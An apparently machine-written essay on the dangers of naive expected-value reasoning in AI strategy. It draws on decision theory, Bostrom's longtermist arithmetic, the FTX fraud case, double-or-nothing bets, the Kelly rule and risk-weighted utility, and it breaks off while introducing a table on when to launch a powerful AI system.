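# The Dangers of Naive Expected-Value Maximization in AI Strategy

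## Expected value, and what makes its use naive

A person who naively maximizes expected value lists the possible results of each act, estimates how likely and how good each one is, multiplies the two, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest total, with no rule outside the calculation to limit the choice. Insurers and investors routinely make similar calculations, usually without controversy. The method is more worrying in AI strategy because many people in the field believe both that advanced AI could kill everyone and that humanity, if it survives, could have an enormously long and good future. When the stakes are that large, almost any act that slightly improves the odds seems to have the higher expected value, including racing to build the technology first, deceiving the public, stealing money for the cause, and using force.

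### The sum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the arithmetic with an umbrella. A walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. If she carries the umbrella she ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather, and she values that at 5. If she leaves it at home she gets 0 when it rains and 10 when it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. In general, for an act A with possible outcomes o:

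EV(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × V(o)

P is the probability of the outcome if she does A, V is its value, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

Suppose the values change but her preferences stay in the same order, with 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. The expected values become 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so she should leave it behind. The result depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better, and a modest revision to those values can reverse it.

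Decision theorists usually speak of expected utility, where utility is how strongly a person prefers an outcome. In ethics, the same formula uses how good the outcome is for everyone, which is the relevant sense in AI strategy.

### The moral ideas behind it

Consequentialism is the view that only consequences determine what is right. Utilitarianism is the version that counts only total wellbeing. Neither has to involve probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences. The entry gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. By that standard Alice acted wrongly, though nobody could blame her. Opponents find this absurd. One response is to judge acts by the consequences that were likely or foreseeable at the time, which is how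 expected value enters ethics from decision theory. Even then, most consequentialists offer it as a standard for judging acts, not as a calculation people should make before each one.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing much good. It is a major source of funds and staff for work on AI risk, and one of its largest donors founded FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. It isn't a moral theory, and someone who believes in inviolable rights can take part in it. But in his notes on the movement, Michael Nielsen points out that its usual definition, from the philosopher Will MacAskill, is inherently maximizing because the aim is to benefit others as much as possible. He adds that many effective altruists back away from this aim quite a bit.

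Some effective altruists are also longtermists. Hayden Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* describes longtermism roughly as the claim that, in at least some of the most important decisions people face today, the morally best option is whichever is best for the long-term future. This claim is strictly about which options are better, and does not state that people ought to choose the best one, let alone that they may use any means to achieve it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, also distinguishes value from duty, but outlines an argument that, on any plausible non-consequentialist theory, its claim about value leads to a matching claim about duty. How much that duty could permit is a separate question, and much of the worry about naive maximization is about people who skip it.

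Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently reduce its chances of developing in a desirable way. Permanent stagnation would count even if civilization survived. Bostrom lists machine intelligence among the technologies that may carry significant existential risk. He also concedes that no rigorous statistical method yields a precise probability for such speculative scenarios, so the P in the formula has to be a reasonable degree of belief.

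### How large stakes swallow the rest

Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He then supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people at a time could live on it sustainably. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

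Suppose someone finds a way to cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected gain of a hundred million (10⁸) lives.

If the only way to get this reduction were to start a war that would certainly kill a million people, the total would fall from a hundred million lives to ninety-nine million, or by one per cent. If it instead required a fraud that wiped out the savings of a hundred thousand families, the total would fall by a tenth of one per cent, even if each family's loss were counted, far too heavily, as equal to a death. An estimate as rough as 10¹⁶ could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the total far more than either of these harms.

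Bostrom also gives a much larger figure, 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, for a future in which most minds run on computers. He writes that if this figure has a one per cent chance of being correct, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs multiply out to 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The error understates his result, so it doesn't weaken his argument. If an error that large makes no difference to the conclusion, neither would subtracting the harm done by any war or fraud.

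Bostrom does not advocate wars or frauds. He remarks that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population, but he does so to show that past disasters are a poor guide to how bad extinction would be. The rule he draws from the arithmetic, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb at best, since there are clearly other moral ends.

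The philosopher Peter Singer, though himself a utilitarian, warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that the lens of existential risk can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" while supplying a rationale for doing almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He did not accuse anyone then writing on the subject of condoning atrocities, but he noted that Marx never contemplated the terror that a regime would carry out in his name. Singer advised favouring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now and in the near future. One reader objected online that the argument proves too much, because a critic could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of farmed animals might one day excuse atrocities too. That objection to the historical analogy seems fair, but it does not change the expected-value arithmetic behind Singer's warning.

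A milder version of the worry involves no wrongdoing. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that a prominent longtermist argument for doing much more to prevent catastrophes goes too far, because it also implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use this argument to guide policy, and they base their case for preventing catastrophes on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

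Counting only living people changes what the calculation favors, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when it would be best to build AI far beyond human ability, judged by the interests of people who already exist. He compares the project to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. On the 2013 arithmetic, by contrast, a rise of one percentage point in extinction risk means 10¹⁴ fewer expected lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive, and no benefit to the living could make up for it. As in the umbrella example, the method is the same in both cases, and the answer depends on what goes into the V column, which here means whose lives are counted.

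### What makes the use naive

Naive expected-value maximization means choosing each act by one's own explicit estimate of its expected value, without correcting for error or setting independent limits on the means used. The naive maximizer decides case by case rather than committing to a policy. Her estimate is a guess at the expected value a better-informed person would assign, but she takes it at face value even when she knows that people in her position tend to miscalculate. She counts lying or stealing against an act only for the damage she expects it to do, so a large enough benefit will always outweigh it.

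A foundation officer choosing between two vaccine projects can use expected value without being naive if she treats it as one input that other considerations can correct or overrule. Suppose her rough estimates are 900 lives saved per million dollars for one project and 300 for the other. She marks down the higher figure because it rests on one small trial, and asks a sceptical colleague to redo the estimate. She would drop either project if it depended on faked safety data, however high its estimate. If a gap remains after these checks, she funds the better project. Expected value still strongly influences her decision, since without it she might have split the money evenly.

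The word "naive" has related uses that are easy to confuse with this one. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* defines naive consequentialism as the view that an agent should at all times be motivated to perform the act that consequentialism requires. The entry also records a looser use, for people who overlook indirect or less visible effects, such as someone who breaks a commonsense moral rule because the immediate results look good and forgets that rule-breaking lowers trust in society and in her own group. Someone who included the loss of trust in her calculation would not be naive in this looser sense. She could still be a naive maximizer, because 10⁸ lives would outweigh the lost trust just as they outweighed the war and the fraud.

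### Three different complaints

Suppose the director of an AI safety institute holds ten million dollars that belong to other people. She estimates that spending the money on research would cut extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point. She weighs the 10⁸ lives she expects this to save against the owners' losses, and takes the money. Most people will say she has gone wrong, but they may mean any of three things, and how to correct the mistake depends on which one they mean.

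They may mean that her estimate is probably wrong. Bostrom himself observes that when an analysis gives some disaster a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden crucial flaw may easily be much greater than that probability. He uses the point to show that small risks may be larger than they look, but it also applies to small benefits. The director claims a gain of one in a hundred million. If there is a one per cent chance that the theft is discovered, discredits her field and thereby raises extinction risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, the expected loss cancels the gain. Nobody can measure either quantity, so she doesn't know whether her act has a positive or a negative expected value. If it is negative, the enormous stakes that seemed to justify the act make the expected loss larger.

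Utilitarians have long taken this complaint seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, many of them argue that most people in most circumstances should not try to calculate utilities, because they are too likely to make serious mistakes. *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* compares this to an archer on a windy day, who hits the target by aiming to one side of it. The way to correct for error is to discount for known biases, seek outside review, and follow firm rules where experience shows that case-by-case judgement goes badly.

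A critic could accept all the director's numbers and still think she has the wrong attitude to risk. Suppose the choice is between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one per cent chance of saving 200,000. The gamble has an expected value of 2,000 lives, so a risk-neutral person, who ranks gambles by expected value alone, would take it, despite a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. For money, Daniel Bernoulli explained caution in 1738, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility recounts. He argued that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 while a pauper cannot, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. That explanation is unavailable if two lives are always worth exactly twice one, as in Bostrom's simplified framework. Anyone who still prefers the certain 1,000 has to reject ranking by expected value,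 and some decision theorists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Better forecasts would not answer this objection, which calls for a different way of ranking gambles.

The remaining complaint is that the money wasn't hers, and that taking it would be wrong even if her estimate were right and the gamble a sensible one. Philosophers isolate this complaint with a case called Transplant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism. Five hospital patients will die without new organs. A sixth person, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them, and a surgeon could save the five by killing him and using his organs. By stipulation, the five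 will recover, the source of the organs will stay secret, nobody will catch the surgeon, and the surgeon knows all this with high probability. These far-fetched details are there to remove the other complaints. They leave almost no error to correct and hardly any gamble to dislike, yet most people still find the operation abominable. They want a side constraint, a limit on permissible means that is not simply weighed against the good the act would do.

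Some utilitarians reply that the surgeon should operate in the imaginary case, but that real doctors should never do anything of the kind because real cases never come with such guarantees. This reply relies entirely on the complaint about error. That may be enough in practice, but if the director's estimate survived every discount and every outside review, these utilitarians would have to tell her to take the money.

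## What the collapse of FTX does and does not show

Unlike the hypothetical institute director who takes other people's money to reduce extinction risk, Sam Bankman-Fried is a real person. He said publicly that he wanted to get rich so that he could give the money away, and a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers of billions of dollars. Critics of naive expected-value maximization cite his case more than any other. Whether it is a good example depends on his motives, which are still in dispute.

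### From earning to give to bankruptcy

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when Will MacAskill suggested that he "earn to give", or take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. He became a trader. He co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX, an exchange where customers could buy and sell digital currencies, in 2019 (The National, *Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026). Investors valued FTX at $32 billion at its peak.

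FTX told customers that their deposits were safe, but Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Alameda obtained about $14 billion of their assets and later repaid some of it. Some of the money came from deposits that customers sent to accounts Alameda controlled, and some came through Alameda's special access at FTX. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*, she said Alameda used the money for trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to its lenders. She also said that Bankman-Fried chose, from several versions, a balance sheet that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers.

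In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. On 7 November Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, saw a spreadsheet showing that the exchange was $7 billion short of what it needed to pay them. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) reports.

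The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

### The appeal, the pardon and the repayments

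A federal appeals court unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to review it. He argues that the trial judge wrongly stopped him from showing that FTX was short of cash but always had enough assets to repay everyone (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). Observers expected the Court to decide later in the year whether to hear the case. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, but the type he requested restores rights such as voting after a prisoner has served his sentence. Donald Trump had already said in January that he would not pardon him (Delouya, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon*, 2026). Bankman-Fried becomes eligible for release in 2044.

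Customers have got their money back if their holdings are valued in dollars at November 2022 prices, as their claims are. According to figures FTX (2026) published before its July payout, that payout brought larger customer claims to 105 per cent of their approved value and small claims to 120 per cent. Many cryptocurrencies have risen a good deal since November 2022, and creditors have repeatedly objected to the use of the old prices, as BTC-ECHO's *900 Millionen US-Dollar* notes. A customer with a larger claim, whose coins were worth $100,000 on the day of the bankruptcy, gets $105,000, even if the same coins would now sell for $300,000.

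The appeals court held that repayment was irrelevant, because customers were victims of fraud from the moment Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. The corresponding moral objection is that the money wasn't his. A naive maximizer can't account for this objection, because to her, taking money without permission and repaying it with interest does the owner no harm, or even does them a favour.

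### Ellison's account of his ethics

Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who "thought the only moral value that mattered was whatever would maximize utility". She said rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework (Weiss, 2023, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*). She also said he would accept a coin flip that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. He had defended a similar gamble in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen.

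Caroline Ellison said that Sam Bankman-Fried's views gradually changed hers and made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal" (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). She added that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send out false balance sheets or take customers' money.

Ellison's testimony needs to be treated with care because she had pleaded guilty, was testifying under a cooperation agreement, and had an obvious interest in tracing her conduct to somebody else's philosophy. The defence also pressed her on how much authority she had held over Alameda's staff and accounting. But when Kaplan sentenced her to two years, he said he had failed to find "the slightest error of fact" in what she told the court, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Caroline Ellison?*. That strongly supports her account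 of the loans and balance sheets, but it is weaker support for her account of how her conscience changed, which nobody else could check. She also gave a reason for her conduct that sounds more like obedience than utilitarianism. When the prosecutor asked whether she had known that using customers' money was wrong, she said yes, and that she had gone on because "Sam told me to".

### Why he did it

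The simplest reading is that Bankman-Fried meant what he said, and that a noble cause became a means of justifying worse and worse behaviour. Netflix's drama *The Altruists*, released in November 2026, tells roughly this story. He had argued for taking large risks in order to donate more for years before he had a trial to influence. He told students at Stanford that if their plan for making money to donate had more than a 30 per cent chance of success, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough, and that the median amount they ended up donating might well be zero. newmoney's *Σαμ Μπάνκμαν Φριντ* reports that in an interview from prison in November 2026 he said several of his investments had an ideological basis, including his stake in the AI company Anthropic. Sceptics point to the expensive property in the Bahamas where he lived while cultivating an image of frugality. But he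 could have paid for that many times over after his first few hundred million dollars, and if he had mainly wanted comfort, he would have done better to sell up then.

Days after the bankruptcy, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried, in private messages she then published, whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, not all of it but a lot. Many readers took this as a confession that he had never cared about doing good. But he may have meant that the front was his professed respect for ordinary honesty. In the same exchange, Piper reminded him that he had once told her not to do unethical things for the greater good, and he disowned much of what he had said in the past. On this reading, his answer fits Ellison's testimony and is evidence that he was a sincere naive utilitarian. The messages can't settle the matter, particularly since, in Kaplan's view, he went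 on to commit perjury repeatedly.

Fraud does not require a philosophical motive. In an ordinary case, the owner of a trading firm that can't pay its debts covers the gap with money that isn't his, then falsifies the accounts so that lenders don't notice. Much of what witnesses described looks like this. Sun testified about records of $2.17 billion in loans to executives, including one of about $370 million to Bankman-Fried, and said he had believed the money was Alameda's own. *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*, from the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, reports that on the day Sun saw the shortfall, Bankman-Fried asked him for possible legal justifications, and Sun could find none that fitted the facts. Ellison also described a bribe of at least $100 million to Chinese officials to unfreeze Alameda's trading accounts, although prosecutors had left that charge out of this trial. She described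 calculations too, but those in the archive's summary concern whether Alameda could meet its lenders' demands without customers' money, which a fraudster with no interest in utilitarianism would also have asked. Kaplan's remark about a very bad bet has the same limitation, since ordinary criminals also weigh their chances of getting caught.

Weak governance explains why nobody stopped Bankman-Fried, but not why he wanted the money. Better controls might well have prevented the theft. FTX automatically closed the positions of customers whose losses grew too large, but it exempted Alameda. Sun tried to change this, but the company collapsed before the change took effect. Sun also admitted that he had relied on what managers told him about customers' assets without checking the accounts himself. Bankman-Fried used weak governance in his defence. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's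 *Samuel Bankman-Fried*, he denied fraud, conceded failures of risk management and said that an $8 billion balance had surprised him. The jury evidently did not believe that mismanagement was the full explanation.

The remaining possibility is that Bankman-Fried's personality produced both his beliefs and his crimes. A person who already enjoys gambling and dislikes rules may well find risk-neutral utilitarianism attractive. Ellison said Bankman-Fried once gave himself a 5 per cent chance of becoming president of the United States. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in effective altruism, wrote after the collapse that he had warned many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, though nobody he had talked to expected fraud on this scale.

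The evidence supports a mixture of these explanations. Ordinary fraud best explains 2022, when Alameda was paying lenders with customers' money and hiding it. The risk-neutral philosophy better explains the earlier years, when Bankman-Fried was already very rich but kept taking larger risks. Most founders grow more cautious as their companies succeed because they have more to lose, but someone who thinks the tenth billion does as much good as the first has less reason to become cautious.

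### Whether effective altruism taught him to gamble

One critique that circulated within the effective altruism movement soon after the collapse distinguished two claims. The first is that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks that crudely approximated expected-value maximization as he understood it. The second is that he was motivated partly by effective altruism, specifically by things its leaders had said.

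The best reply to the claim about Bankman-Fried's risk-taking is that he miscalculated the expected value. In his public talks, the worst outcome of a gamble was having nothing left to donate, so he counted failure as zero. That is roughly correct for someone betting her own savings. Suppose instead that a founder has $10 billion of her own, holds $8 billion for her customers, and bets all $18 billion on an even chance of doubling it. If she wins, she has $36 billion, repays the customers and keeps $28 billion. If she loses, she has nothing and owes $8 billion. The expected value of her position is (28 − 8) / 2 = $10 billion, the same as before the bet. If she counts the loss as zero instead of −$8 billion, the bet seems to be worth $14 billion. The extra $4 billion is her customers' expected loss, which she has counted as her own gain. This reply doesn't excuse Bankman-Fried, and it is compatible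 with the claim, which was only about a crude approximation. But it means a careful user of expected value could condemn the bet without rejecting the theory.

The claim about where Bankman-Fried learned to think this way rests on public statements. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organization, he argued that more good is always more good, and that a donor would need at least $100 billion before running out of useful things to fund. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. The organization's summary called this approach to philanthropy totally rational. The critique also suggested that without the push towards earning to give, Bankman-Fried might have gone to work directly on animal welfare, and that without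 the argument that good done rises in proportion to money given, he might have cashed out after Alameda's first successes.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has pointed out that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he encountered the movement. It therefore did not give him the basic theory, though it may still have given him his career plan and a good deal of praise. In the movement's defence, 80,000 Hours did tell ambitious people to limit their downsides, but it mostly discussed risks to the risk-taker, such as running out of rent money, and said little about customers or charities that come to depend on a donor. The movement is easier to defend on lying, because its explicit statements put more weight on integrity than those of most groups, and even one of its critics thought it discouraged deception. On this evidence, effective altruism bears some responsibility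 for his appetite for risk and very little for his dishonesty.

### What one case can establish

The outcome of a bet is poor evidence of whether the bet was a good one, since a bet with excellent odds can lose and one with poor odds can win. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold Bankman-Fried's 8 per cent stake in Anthropic, which newmoney calculates would be worth $160 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Even a gain that large would not have shown that he was right to use customers' money.

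Sam Bankman-Fried's case also cannot show how much a belief in maximizing expected value raises the chance of fraud. Many people heard the same arguments from the same speakers and stole nothing, and many fraudsters have never read any moral philosophy. An estimate would require comparing fraud rates among people who hold the belief and people who do not, and FTX provides only one case from the first group.

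The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a single case, but it can still refute the generalization that someone who reasons openly about doing the most good, with clever colleagues around him, will at least take into account the obvious harms of breaking the rules. If Bankman-Fried was sincere, he missed or badly underrated those harms, including the damage to the causes he meant to fund. If he was not, people who admired his reasoning about expected value were wrong to treat it as a sign of good character.

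Ellison's testimony about herself is also useful because it doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's sincerity. If her account is accurate, she became more willing to lie and steal partly because she had absorbed a theory from him that left no room for rules against either, and that could have happened whether or not he believed it.

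## Risk neutrality and double-or-nothing bets

In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised two caveats. The two Earths must not interact, since people might have colonized the other one anyway. He would also want to know, in real life, how anyone could be sure of the odds. He set both caveats aside and did not dispute that he would keep playing. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence" (transcript, Conversations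 with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022).

In a double-or-nothing bet on the Earth, each round has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the number of Earths and a 49 per cent chance of destroying them all. One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, against 1 for refusing. After n rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ Earths, but the probability that any Earth survives is 0.51ⁿ. Ten rounds give an expected value of 1.22 Earths and a survival probability of about 0.12 per cent, or one in 840. All of that expected value comes from the one case in 840 in which every round succeeds and there are 1,024 Earths.

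A risk-neutral player who is still in the game also never has a reason to stop, because another round always raises the expected value by 2 per cent. Yet if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything, even though each decision to continue raised the expected value. This contradiction disappears when the number of rounds is fixed. Preferring a 0.12 per cent chance of 1,024 Earths to the certainty of one is consistent, even if it seems strange.

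### Money and lives

The usual case for risk neutrality among altruists is about money. Bernoulli's reason for caution mostly disappears when someone is giving the money away, because a donor adds to a pool that other people also fill, and her gift is usually too small to change how much good the next dollar does.

Suppose the good a cause does rises with the logarithm of its total funding, so each doubling of the budget adds the same amount. Other donors supply $10 billion. A donor who bets her entire $10 million at double or nothing needs only a 50.03 per cent chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, so she should accept Cowen's odds. A donor who bets $10 billion needs a 63 per cent chance, so she should refuse them.

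By 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the few donors large enough for this to matter. Cowen suggested to him that effective altruism was now short of people rather than funds because of his money and that of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. Bankman-Fried thought this was exaggerated and said he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively. But he also said on Conversations with Tyler that the movement needed new ideas for spending money before it could absorb all it was going to have. If so, an extra ten billion dollars would have done less good than the ten billion before it.

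The argument also fails when many small donors make the same bet. If a thousand donors each bet $10 million at Cowen's odds on separate coin flips, they end up with a total of between about $9.6 billion and $10.8 billion 95 per cent of the time. If they all hold the same cryptocurrency, they are in effect betting on a single flip, and 49 per cent of the time the cause gets nothing from them. The argument also fails when other people bear part of the loss, as FTX's customers did.

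None of this reasoning supports playing Cowen's game with the Earth, because there are no other Earths to absorb the loss. Risk neutrality there has to rest on the claim that every life counts equally, however many others there are, so a second Earth is worth exactly as much as the first. Bankman-Fried held both views, but a person can accept the argument about small donations and reject the one about lives.

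### The Kelly rule

Careful gamblers don't stake everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling their money. Many follow a rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. For repeated bets at even money, the bettor stakes a fraction of her wealth equal to her probability of winning minus her probability of losing, here 0.51 − 0.49, or 2 per cent. This maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. Her wealth typically grows by only about 0.02 per cent a round, or 22 per cent over a thousand rounds, but she never goes broke because she never stakes all of it.

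The Kelly rule does not settle how much to bet for someone who values each life equally. After ten rounds, the Kelly bettor's expected wealth is 1.004 times her starting amount, while the expected wealth of someone who stakes everything each round is 1.22 times the starting amount. A risk-neutral person can agree that the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer over a long run, but still counts in full the winnings from the rare case in which the other bettor wins every round.

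Kelly's rule works as a moral principle only if the value of lives rises with the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand people to two thousand would then be as good as going from a billion to two billion. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, anyone who held this view would also have to refuse any gain that carried a chance of extinction, however small. If every option carried such a chance, they couldn't rank the options. In any case, Kelly's rule would stake only 2 per cent of the Earth in Cowen's game, and the game doesn't allow partial stakes.

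### Recklessness and timidity

These cases raise the general question of how far a bigger prize can make up for a smaller chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every answer has an unpleasant consequence. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. The person makes 50,000 trades, ends up with a less than one in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

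Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, a gamble with that probability of some large enough finite payoff counts as better. They call a theory timid if, in some cases, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Anyone who wants to avoid both has to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

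Refusing Cowen's game is not timid in this sense, because accepting would mean giving up 49 percentage points of safety only to double the payoff. But someone who refuses it and accepts the devil's first few trades still has to say where she would stop and why.

The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a possible consequence with two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion (10¹⁰) years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happiness, making the first gamble better. A ceiling also makes the value of present acts depend on distant events. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, total value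 might already be near its limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then add very little.

Ignoring probabilities below some tiny cut-off is no better. A chance at 10⁸⁰ lives just below the cut-off would count for less than a chance at a single life just above it.

Recklessness has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Cowen mentioned, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. The gamble's expected value is infinite but every prize is finite, so a risk-neutral player would trade whatever she won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas prove that reckless theories in general have this problem, unless they reject the even more plausible principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They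 also show that, given very weak further assumptions, a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Bankman-Fried admitted to Cowen that he had no good account of infinite values, but he didn't think this was a reason to ignore them.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that nobody has to choose, because people can abandon formal decision theory when it leads to paradox and can sometimes violate it without being irrational. This is a reasonable basis for refusing the devil's offer, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to take a large risk with humanity's future, who still needs some way to make that decision.

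### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory on which a rational person can rank gambles more cautiously than expected value does. In the notation of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, the risk-weighted expected utility of an act A is:

REU(A) = Σ [r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] × u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, p(≥x) is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and p(>x) is the probability of a better one. The risk function r rises continuously from 0 to 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the term in square brackets is the probability of x, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², worse outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes get less.

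Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who values every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The risky reserve has an expected value of 50, so Sheila goes there if she is risk-neutral. If she is risk-averse and weights probabilities by r(q) = q², its value falls to 0.5² × 100 = 25, and she takes the certain 49. Many people find that choice sensible, and the risk-weighted theory allows it even if the hundredth species matters to her as much as the first.

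Being cautious in each choice separately can lead to a worse total. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) gives Sheila a second trip, on which she can either see 49 species for certain or take the reverse of the earlier gamble, seeing 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. If she plays safe on both trips she sees 98 species, but if she takes both gambles she is sure to see 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both trips in advance, she will plan for them together and take the gambles. Altruists who fund many separate projects are often in Sheila's position, since one project's success can make up for another's failure, but this does not apply to bets on the whole world.

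With r(q) = q², a player values one round of Cowen's game at 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 Earths and refuses. But if the prize is four Earths, she values the round at 1.04 and plays, and she has the same reason to play the next one. Even if she evaluates ten rounds in advance as one gamble, she values it at 1.49 Earths, although her chance of survival is still 0.12 per cent. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory remains reckless unless utility has an upper limit, because a large enough prize can compensate for any positive weight, however small.

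### An illustrative decision to launch powerful AI

Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to launch a very powerful AI system. A successful launch multiplies the world's value by m, and a failed one leaves nothing. Without the launch, the world keeps its present value of 1, which includes the value of its future. If the probability of failure is x, a risk-neutral person launches when (1 − x) × m > 1, so she accepts any risk below 1 − 1/m. A risk-averse person with r(q) = q² launches when (1 − x)² × m > 1, which gives her a lower limit of 1 − 1/√m.

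The last column of the table uses a more cautious risk function. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. That means r(½) = 1/6, which corresponds to r(q) = qᵏ with k of about 2.6.

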